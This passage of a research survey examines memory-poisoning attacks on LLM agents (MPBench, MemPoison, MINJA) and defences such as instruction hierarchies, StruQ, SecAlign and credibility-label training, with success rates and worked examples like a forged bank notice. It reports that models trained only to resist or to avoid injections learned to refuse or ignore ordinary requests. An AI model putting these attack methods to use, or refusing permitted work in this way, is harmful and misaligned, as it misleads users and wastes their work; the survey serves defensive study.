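MPBench also contains evidence that an agent can avoid many ordinary-looking attacks without a detector. Dash and colleagues ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a judge model checked the agent's memory for the planted content. In a later session, the researchers asked a related question to see whether the agent would act on that content. In the table, the "acted on" columns count only the attacks that the agent had saved to memory.

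| Planted text | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: saved | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that a user's reply triggers | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False account of a past task | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
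| Harmful step in a procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Dash and colleagues ran the last attack only on HERMES, because OpenClaw doesn't create procedures in the way that attack requires. The plausible facts most resemble the Northfield record. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of cases in which such a fact changed the agent's later behaviour, about 0.5% for OpenClaw and about 27% for HERMES. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. According to the researchers, OpenClaw retrieved records only when the model called a search tool.

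This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the risk by making an agent save less. It doesn't show that OpenClaw recognized the false facts, because Dash and colleagues don't report how often either agent saved genuine facts of the same kind. If OpenClaw decides what to save only from a text's contents, it must leave out a genuine notice whenever it would leave out a forged one with the same wording. The owner might then have to supply Northfield's account number again every month. That may be acceptable for a bank account, but a memory that omits most plausible facts isn't very useful.

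Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *MemPoison*. They tested ten models on 1,227 cases and counted how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted. Without a defence, this happened in 62.6% of cases. The rate fell to 20.1% when the system checked each new record for consistency before saving it, and to 17.8% when a judge model decided what to save. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 94% with either defence.

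The simplest attacks in this test resemble the Northfield case. Each plants a single false record, saying for example that a company's software service has moved to a new address. The consistency check reduced the success rate of these attacks from 45.4% to 4.8%. The check probably compares a new record with what the agent already has in memory. If so, it uses more than one text, and the result doesn't contradict the claim about identical texts. But a genuine move would also conflict with the old address. The clean runs left out the planted record without putting a genuine update in its place, so they don't show how many real changes the check would have blocked. The paper's examples also use web addresses containing the word "attacker". If the test cases do too, the judge had a clue that a sensible forger would leave out.

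Both defences worked less well when the harm wasn't visible in a single record. Some attacks split a false claim across several records that were harmless on their own, and the consistency check reduced their success rate from 51.7% to 22.5%. Others planted a record that mattered only in a certain situation, such as preparing a monthly report, and their success rate fell from 76.7% to 27.8%. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists several recent attacks of both kinds, as well as one that disguises malicious records as technical facts.

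Gao and colleagues also tried a standard filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable. It lowered the attacker's success rate only to 58.6%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 94.4% to 61.3%. A sentence reporting that a supplier has changed banks is not improbable, and many useful records are oddly worded.

### Records that the agent wrote itself

A planted record can look even more ordinary if the agent wrote it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that lead the agent to reason wrongly, for instance by treating one patient's data as another's. The agent stores this reasoning as an example and may follow it when somebody else asks about the same patient. The attack, called MINJA, produced the wrong reasoning for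 98.2% of the attacker's questions on average and for 76.8% of later test questions about the same patient, drug, product or term. Most of the experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so these rates are not a guide to current models.

Memory systems often search by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning so that similar texts have similar lists. The embeddings of the planted records overlapped with those of benign ones, and Dong and colleagues concluded that a filter based on similarity couldn't separate them. This overlap is expected, because a planted record has to resemble ordinary questions for the search to find it.

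The researchers then asked GPT-4o to screen users' questions. One prompt described the kind of substitution used against the medical agent, and a more general one asked about any potential risk. The last column shows how often the general prompt flagged harmless questions.

| Agent's task | Attacks caught, targeted prompt | Attacks caught, general prompt | False alarms, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
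| Medical records, MIMIC-III database | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Medical records, eICU database | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Online shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| General questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The targeted prompt worked almost perfectly against the attack it described and was useless elsewhere. The general prompt caught about 90% of the attacks on both medical databases, but it also flagged 6% of the harmless questions for eICU and 68% for the other database. A developer who tested it only on eICU would have missed the higher rate. The screener also had an easier task than an agent reading its memory later, because many of the attacker's questions still contained the added text that misled the agent.

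Adding harmless records sometimes weakened the attack. On MIMIC-III, it succeeded 68.9% of the time when other users had asked 25 harmless questions and 31.1% when they had asked 100. On eICU the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in online shopping it hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that because MIMIC-III questions are short and similar to one another, harmless records more often filled the few retrieval slots. The agent probably followed fewer planted records there because it saw fewer of them, rather than because it had become better at doubting them.

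Sharma's defence makes use of this dilution. It draws five records at random from those that match a question, lets the model answer, repeats this five times and takes the majority answer. If one of *m* matching records is bad, a draw includes it with probability 5/*m*, which is 45% for 11 records and 25% for 20. The defence cut the success rate of attacks from at least 93% to 37.8% with 11 matching records and 8.0% with 20. However, it relies on a judge model to sort the answers into correct and malicious ones, and a judge that sees only text can't always tell them apart. It also needs other records that lead to the right answer. The agent paying Northfield may have only one record of the new account, and a random draw is as likely to leave that record out if it is genuine as if a fraudster planted it.

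## Prompt injection defences that train models to rank their sources

A model can't tell a forged bank notice from a genuine one with the same wording, so a defence has to use other information. To stop prompt injection, several research groups have trained models to treat text differently according to the channel it came through, such as the developer's system prompt, the user's message or a web search result. This works well against simple attacks. Commercial models already receive such training, so it would be convenient if it also taught agents to discount unverified records.

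### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of messages to determine which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the models of the time often gave every instruction the same priority, like a computer that runs any program with full administrator rights. Their ranking puts the system message first, followed by the user's message, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs.

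A model should still follow many lower-ranked instructions. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so, because the request fits the developer's purpose. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. If the customer tells the chatbot to sell a car for $1, the instruction is misaligned and the model should ignore it.

To build training examples for aligned instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they used a method called context ignorance, which trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

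They assumed that every instruction in a web page or other tool output is misaligned. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to insert instructions into search results that would divert the first model, then trained the first model to give its original answer anyway. In their example, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night's game. One search result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and another gives the score as 121–105. The model correctly ignores the instruction and reports the score, although the example doesn't show that the page with the score is reliable.

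Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Its robustness improved by up to 63% over a version trained without them, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness also improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack absent from the training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. The model followed harmless instructions almost as often as before, but it did worse on two sets of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without any training, worked much less well.

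### Newer training data

OpenAI has since added a role for developers, so its order is now system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for combining instructions from these roles. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *Cᵢ* the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, starting with the highest-ranked role. Then

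*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if at least one response is in both sets, and *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ otherwise

For example, the system message may forbid the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the model drops the request because no response can satisfy both instructions. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model should follow both instructions by replying in French without revealing the PIN.

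Each training task in IH-Challenge pairs a simple rule from a higher-ranked source, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi", with a slot for an attack from a lower-ranked source. An attacker model tries several messages against the current version of the model being trained and keeps improving them. A short program then checks whether the response obeyed the rule. Because a model could score well by refusing anything suspicious, some tasks penalize refusal. In one, the system message contains a password and a note that it isn't confidential, and the attacker rewrites a harmless request for the password so that it looks forbidden.

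This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, but only from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. The latter rate fell to 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own responses for violations.

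Training lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older model o1 from 71% to 66%. Leaving out the tasks that penalize refusal had a larger effect, lowering the score on harmless requests from 95% to 83%. The same problem would arise with memory, since a model trained only on bad records can do well by ignoring every record.

Other researchers have changed the training examples or the ranking itself. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system's and user's instructions relate. Guo and colleagues object that its tasks are harder than necessary, its attacks are fixed, and it is more prone to over-refusal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and accounts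 for how severe a violation is. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gives a model two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each to produce one correct and one incorrect answer, so no human or model has to write them.

### Separating instructions from data

A simpler approach has only two ranks, instructions and data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a weakness of early payphones, which carried control signals and speech on the same line. A caller could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset. Phone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, and StruQ tries to separate instructions from data in the same way for language models.

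Its first component is ordinary software that assembles the model's input. The software marks the start of the instruction and the data with reserved delimiters and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't type a convincing boundary. The second component is training on a mix of examples, half of which are normal. In a quarter of the examples, the researchers add a second instruction to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task. They train the model to respond only to the real instruction in every example.

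The StruQ paper tests its defence on 208 tasks in which the attacker tries to make the model print "Hacked!". Hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time against the undefended Llama and Mistral models, and at most 2% of the time with StruQ. But GCG, an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string that works, still succeeded against StruQ 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

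Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) point out in *SecAlign* that StruQ's training shows the model a good answer but never a bad one to avoid. They use preference training, in which the model sees two answers to the same input and learns to favour one. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data says the function should determine whether a number is prime. The researchers add the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" to the data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

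If *x* is the input, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one, training minimizes the loss

*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_w* | *x*)] − *β* log [π_θ(*y_l* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_l* | *x*)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the natural logarithm of the rejected answer's probability by 30 and leaves the preferred answer's unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.05.

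On two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the strongest optimized attack succeeded 1% and 8% of the time with SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. SecAlign didn't reduce the models' general usefulness in this study. In larger tests, however, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *Meta-SecAlign*) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model could hardly work as an agent any more. The table compares the undefended model with SecAlign and their improved version. AgentDojo tests agents that call tools, WASP tests web navigation, and SEP uses thousands of general tasks, each with a different injected instruction.

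| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP: tasks completed, no attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP: attacks that succeeded | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| "Hacked!" test: GCG attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo means very little, because the agent did almost nothing for users or attackers. The researchers traced much of the problem to SecAlign's training, which always put the injected instructions at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's request. For example, when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

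Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data. With everything else unchanged, this raised task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. It also uses the original model's answers as training targets, so the model doesn't learn another system's style. The defended model completed more tasks than the undefended one, but this seems peculiar to this version of Llama, which often failed to produce working tool calls. On Qwen3.6-27B, completion fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

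### Marking the source inside the model

A delimiter marks where a passage begins, and the model has to work out for every later word which passage it belongs to. Two methods instead attach the source to each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. A model normally converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends only on the token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list of numbers that depends on the source:

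*e* = *E*_token[*x*] + *E*_segment[*h*]

Here *x* is the token and *h* is its level in the hierarchy, from 0 to 3. The model learns the four segment embeddings during fine-tuning. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token one representation when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. Developers can add ASIDE to an existing model because it changes only the embedding step.

The software assigns these marks, so an attacker can't produce one by typing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests adding roles where a single channel now serves conflicting purposes, for example a role for plans, which agents often abandon halfway through a task. A separate role for memory, with its own mark, would fit the same argument, since a developer wants an agent to use its records but not to obey everything in them. But a mark that meant only "memory" wouldn't help the model tell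 the genuine Northfield notice from the forged one, because both would have it.

### Learning position instead of source

SecAlign's problem with the last instruction is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a feature that usually accompanies the right answer instead of the rule its trainers intended. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to separate system text from user text relied on the task type or on how close a passage was to the beginning. With one training set, they treated earlier text as instructions and later text as data. This shortcut works in a standard prompt, where the system message comes first, but fails when the order changes.

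*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conflicts between instructions. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a statistical model based on position closed about 50% to 61% of the gap between a uniform guess and the study's reference prediction. One that accounted for the task closed about 60% to 73%. The Qwen3 models tested are small, and larger ones may rely less on position.

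For agents with memory, position is a particularly poor guide to a text's authority. One system loads a memory file at the start of the context, and another inserts search results after the user's request. A model that treats early text as instructions would give the same note more authority in the first system than in the second. An evaluation that uses only one layout might miss this, because the model could rank its sources correctly there by relying on position.

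### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Defences that look robust against fixed attacks often fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight defences it tested.

*SecOPD* (2026), a newer training method, responds to this by using on-policy distillation, in which a model practises on its own answers and receives more detailed feedback than a preference between two complete answers. In its developers' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find effective injections, succeeded 94.0% of the time when Meta-SecAlign protected the model and 9.0% when SecOPD did. The difference was much smaller on AgentDojo, a standard test that uses fixed attacks, where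 the rates were 5.5% and 4.7%.

*SecPO* (2026) generates attacks during training. An attacker model proposes several injections for each example, a judge model scores the responses, and the model being defended trains on the most effective injection. This process took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Meta-SecAlign can train a model of the same size in under half an hour on eight. The SecPO researchers have released their optimized examples, so other developers can avoid most of that computation.

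OpenAI has done something similar on a larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that improved by playing against the models it attacked. The company says it used this attacker to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust to prompt injections". Yet GPT-5.6 Luna often acted on the optimized planted text in Yang and colleagues' memory benchmark. These findings may not conflict, since Luna may have received different training from the rest of the GPT-5.6 family and a memory benchmark poses a different problem. Still, they are a reason not to assume that robustness to prompt injection carries over to memory.

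### When the text states a fact

These methods teach models to ignore commands, but the Northfield record doesn't contain one. Much of the training also rewards the model for using the data it receives. Suppose a developer makes a SecAlign example from the Northfield case. The instruction is to pay the invoice, and the data consists of the record of the new account followed by the question about dinosaurs. The rejected answer is still that dinosaurs are extinct. The preferred answer is to pay the new account, as the model would have done without that question, so a model could learn this example perfectly and still send the money to a fraudster.

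The basketball example has the same structure. The model is right to ignore the order to forward the conversation, and it is right to repeat the score because the example assumes that the page is accurate. The training doesn't teach models to question plain statements and often rewards them for relying on them, though this doesn't show that it makes models more likely to accept false ones.

A developer could apply context ignorance to false statements as well, by training the model to act as if it had never seen the forged notice. The agent would then ask the owner for Northfield's account number. But the developer would also have to train the model to use genuine notices, and because these have the same wording as the forged one, the model could learn only one policy for both.

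Resistance to injected commands may also be a poor predictor of resistance to planted records. Torres and colleagues tested five memory agents. ExpeL usually followed ordinary injections, unlike most of the others, but it acted on planted records least often. A developer who had run only the injection test would have rated ExpeL among the weakest, though five agents are too few to establish a general relationship.

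Training against injected commands should help more at the write step. These defences teach a model to ignore commands in a tool's output, such as an email that orders the agent to save something. But many agents save useful information without such a command, because the developer's system prompt instructs them to. An agent that saves a forged bank notice under that policy is following its highest-ranked instruction, and a stronger hierarchy would only make it follow that instruction more reliably.

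Repeated claims are another possible weakness. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on news articles that each contained 2 to 10 versions of the same injected command, and the attack success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. They did not test attacks that spread supporting text across several messages, as several records derived from one email would.

### Standing instructions

Users also store commands on purpose. The owner of the firm might tell the agent to send the accountant a copy of every invoice, and expect it to remember. If the system later returns the stored request as a tool's output, a model trained by Wallace and colleagues' method should ignore it, because the training treats every instruction from a tool as misaligned. The owner would then have to repeat the request with every invoice. Wallace and colleagues say the rule is part of their current version and suggest that later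 work could refine it.

The rule in IH-Challenge is more flexible, because it allows a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Sending a copy to the accountant is compatible with sending the invoice to the customer, so the agent should do both. But a forged record that tells the agent to send copies to a fraudster's address is also compatible with sending the invoice to the customer. If neither the system nor the owner has forbidden additional recipients, the agent can follow all the instructions at once, so there is no conflict for the ranking to settle and the rule allows the forged instruction.

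If stored instructions had the same rank as the user's messages, the agent would follow the ones the user really gave. The user could also change a stored preference later. In a prompt that Guo and colleagues wrote for a monitoring model, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same authority. Under that rule, a request for a window seat would override a stored preference for the aisle. But a forged preference would also have the user's authority.

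### Where memory belongs in the ranking

Meta-SecAlign relies on the system to tell the model which parts of the input to trust, and its developers say it offers no protection when the agent has to work this out for itself. That assumption is reasonable for a web page, which the software can mark as untrusted. But a memory store mixes text from several levels of the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists safety policies, developers' guidance, users' requests and information found online among the things a model must rank, and an agent could save something derived from any of them.

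This is harder when the agent rewords what it stores. Wallace and colleagues rank a model's outputs above tool outputs. When an agent reads an email and saves a one-sentence summary, the sentence is the model's output, but the claim came through a tool. Ranking the record by who worded it would move the claim up a level. Ranking it by origin would avoid this, but the system must then save the origin with the record. A sample system prompt in the same paper puts retrieved documents in the lowest rank, along with web pages. This is safer, but it again demotes anything the user asked the agent to remember.

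OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules on authority have the same difficulty with memory, because applying them requires knowing whose instruction a text contains. When a record is in the agent's own words, the channel that returns it doesn't show who gave the instruction.

Some systems have loaded memory into the system prompt, which is more dangerous when the model has learned the instruction hierarchy. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a trained model gives text more influence once it has a privileged label. Models learn this even from ordinary conversation data, because the models in those conversations nearly always obey the system prompt. In the version of Claude Code that Cisco tested, a planted note therefore had more authority than the user's request. Under a strict ranking, an old preference for aisle seats in the system prompt would also override a new request for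 a window seat.

Moving memory to a lower rank, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, removes this advantage, but it would not change what happens with the Northfield record. A model that followed its training perfectly would use the account number to carry out the owner's request, whether the number came from the system prompt or from a tool.

SecAlign's preference method doesn't require the rejected answer to be a response to a command. A developer could apply its loss to two examples that contain the same bank notice. In one, a reliable label shows that the owner confirmed the account, and the preferred action is to pay. In the other, the label shows that the notice came from an email nobody has checked, and the preferred action is to phone the supplier. The model would have to use the label to get both right.

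## Training models to discount by source reliability

Training on identical bank notices with different source labels might teach a model only to phone whenever the label says "email". Discounting is harder because the model has to lower its confidence in a claim roughly in proportion to the source's unreliability, and still use the claim when the stakes are low. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent to do this with the unverified records in its memory. The closest experiments provide fairly good evidence that models can learn to respond to a sign of unreliability, but much weaker evidence that they learn how strongly to respond.

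### Rewarding the right amount of doubt

Suppose an agent's records come equally often from two sources. Claims from the first are right 95% of the time, and claims from the second 60% of the time. For each record, the agent reports a probability *q* that the claim is right, and the trainer scores the report against the truth. The Brier score works here just as it does for the probability that a record is bad. If a source is right with probability *r*, the expected score is

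*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = *r*(1 − *r*) + (*q* − *r*)²

The agent controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *r*. Lower scores are better, so the agent should report 0.95 for the first source and 0.60 for the second. The table compares this policy with others.

| Policy | Report for the 95% source | Report for the 60% source | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match each source | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.144 |
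| Treat the poor source as a coin toss | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.149 |
| Ignore the source | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.174 |
| Believe everything | 1 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Treat the poor source as always wrong | 0.95 | 0 | 0.324 |

Treating the poor source as always wrong is worse than believing everything, because 60% of its claims are true. The same rule therefore discourages both trusting a source too much and discounting it too much, provided the trainer knows which claims were true.

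Under the Brier score, the reward for telling two sources apart depends on the square of the difference between their error rates, so it is tiny when errors are rare. If the sources are wrong 0.1% and 1% of the time, telling them apart improves the score by less than half a percent, although that difference can decide whether a $1,000 invoice is worth a phone call to check. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, improves by about 6%.

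A trainer can also reward the result of the action. In the earlier example, a firm had 80 account numbers from its owner and 20 from emails. Paying every $1,000 invoice without a call loses an average of $2.80 per record, while phoning about the emailed accounts lowers the average total cost to $1.80 per record.

### Random tags as sources

The clearest evidence that training can teach a model which sources to believe comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the alias, such as that xyz was a queen.

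Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, and definitions with the second never did. In a second stage of training, the researchers added definitions of new aliases under both tags, without any questions. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. Because the tags were meaningless, the model must have learned their reliability from the first stage. When the researchers made the tags uninformative, the model stopped treating them differently.

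When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias was, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with the model having a general understanding of reliability. An agent that behaved the same way would believe records from an unfamiliar source more readily than records from a source that had always been accurate.

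The experiment also studied changes to a model's parameters, whereas an agent reads its records in the prompt. When the definitions were in the prompt, the researchers saw ordinary learning from context, not the effect they were studying. In a further test, a simple classifier could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, which suggests that the model had not kept the tag. Such a model might rely on some facts less than others without being able to tell a user why.

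### Credibility labels in the prompt

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) put a label of high, medium or low credibility before each document in the prompt. To make training examples, they gave GPT-3.5 a question, labelled documents and the correct answer, and asked it to explain the answer with reference to the labels. They then fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral on about 15,000 examples.

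In training, the labels reflected only each document's relevance to the question. In some tests, they also reflected a document's age or source. The test most similar to a poisoned memory had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news and mixed real articles with fake ones written by language models. Every fake article had a low label. The table gives the results when three quarters of the articles were fake and all the models could see the labels.

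| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 21.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned without labels | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, fine-tuned with labels | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with labels | 61.3% |

The Mistral result looks like strong evidence that a model can learn to use credibility labels. The LLaMA results suggest a smaller effect, because fine-tuning on similar questions without labels produced most of the improvement. The remaining 6 points may come partly from the written explanations, which the comparison model also trained without. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original LLaMA model probably struggled with the task itself. Pan and colleagues report no comparable control for Mistral.

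Training with labels for relevance still helped the models use labels for source reliability in testing, which is encouraging because it suggests they learned something about what "low credibility" means. They didn't learn to discount perfectly, since the better model got almost 40% of the questions wrong. The researchers also scored only final answers, so the results don't show whether the models trusted each source as much as its reliability warranted.

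A simpler approach is to delete every document with a low label. On questions whose answers change over time, this raised Mistral 7B Instruct's score from 67.9% to 80.0%, not far below the 83.5% of the model trained on labels. On the fake news test, deletion lowered the score from 31.5% to 22.3%, even though it removed all the fake articles. Pan and colleagues argue that imprecise labels cause useful documents to be deleted. This is plausible because real articles also received low labels if the retrieval software judged them irrelevant, but the 22.3% score is below chance and so is poor evidence for any explanation.

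When more accurate labels marked exactly the passages that supported the answer, the trained LLaMA 7B model's average score on three sets of general questions rose from 46.6% to 61.0%. The model can also use such labels to find the answer, so part of the gain has nothing to do with trust. Asking a model to judge reliability itself seems much less useful. In a preliminary test reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), prompting gpt-oss-20b to assess how trustworthy retrieved documents were raised its score on questions about common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

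### Using what the model already knows

Other researchers have trained models to compare a claim with what the model already knows. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the goal situated faithfulness, which means giving the correct answer both when the document in the prompt is true and when it is false. They measure it by averaging the model's accuracy with true documents and its accuracy with false ones.

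Their training method starts from the model's own answer. If that answer is wrong, the researchers give the model a correct document and ask it to explain why the document is right. They then tell it, falsely, that the document is wrong, and ask it to argue for its own answer. Preference training teaches the model to favour the first explanation over the second. When the model's own answer is right and the document is wrong, the preferred explanation defends the model's answer. Averaged over the six test sets, Llama-3 8B scored as follows:

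| Method | With true documents | With false documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the document directly | 91.8% | 10.2% | 51.0% |
| Prompt to weigh document against own knowledge | 79.5% | 27.5% | 53.5% |
| The same prompt after preference training | 82.5% | 42.3% | 62.4% |

Training improved accuracy on both true and false documents compared with the prompt alone. Compared with simply using the document, it lowered accuracy by about 9 points on true documents and raised it by 32 points on false ones. This increases overall accuracy if half of the documents are false, as in this test, but reduces it if 1 in 100 is false.

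The method also can't raise accuracy with false documents above accuracy with no document, because a false document can't help a model answer a question it couldn't answer before. For Llama-3 8B that limit was 47.4%, and the trained model came close to it. An agent has no prior knowledge of Northfield's account number, so its limit on that question is zero. The useful response to a doubtful bank record is to check it, but this measure doesn't count checking as a correct answer.

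Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared training models on examples of resisting wrong claims, examples of accepting right ones, or an equal mixture. They made the examples by having two small models debate trivia questions and scoring each reply by how many correct answers followed from it. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the correct answer.

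| Training | Started right, heard a wrong claim | Started wrong, heard a right claim | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The model trained only to resist became almost impossible to correct. In some runs it also learned to refuse to answer, which probably explains why it did no better than the original model at keeping right answers. But it scored best of the four on a separate misinformation test, adopting false claims 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced model and 61% for the untrained one. A developer who ran only that test would have chosen this model without seeing that it ignores most corrections.

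The researchers tested which features predicted when a balanced model would change its answer. The two that mattered were the probabilities the model gave to its original answer and to the alternative. How confident each speaker sounded made no significant difference. Judging by plausibility in this way is sensible for trivia questions, but it doesn't help a model choose between two unfamiliar account numbers, because both are equally plausible.

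### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Newer experiments use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for working out for itself how to handle bad material. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on search results that mixed good evidence with false summaries, outdated claims and injected instructions. The reward was +1 for a complete and correct answer that adopted none of the bad material, −1 for adopting any of it, and 0 for a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal. One version used fixed rules to assign these scores and another used a judge model.

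| Result on 325 test questions | Before training | Trained with rules | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer without bad material | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct answer, with or without bad material | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Adopted bad material | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Followed an injected instruction (275 questions) | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

None of the changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that the approach can't work, because training lasted only 130 updates, with one run per reward. The scoring may also have been too strict. It searched both the model's reasoning and its answer for forbidden phrases, and recognized a rejection only if a word such as "false" appeared nearby. A model could therefore lose credit for repeating a false claim in order to reject it.

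The reward could have encouraged the model to refuse everything, because a refusal scored 0 while the untrained model's usual performance would have averaged about −0.5. The trained models rarely refused, but they might have learned to with longer training. The reward also depended on whether the model adopted particular phrases, so the model didn't learn from it how much to believe a source that is right 60% of the time.

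Some recent training methods reward models for relying on the supplied text. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards answers for being correct and for agreeing with the evidence in the prompt, and reports that unsupported claims fell by a factor of nearly five. This is useful when the evidence is sound, but if the prompt contained a forged notice, the reward for agreement would favour answers that agree with the forgery. *SOAR* (2026) trains search agents to consider where information comes from, but leaves better ways to verify retrieved evidence to future work.

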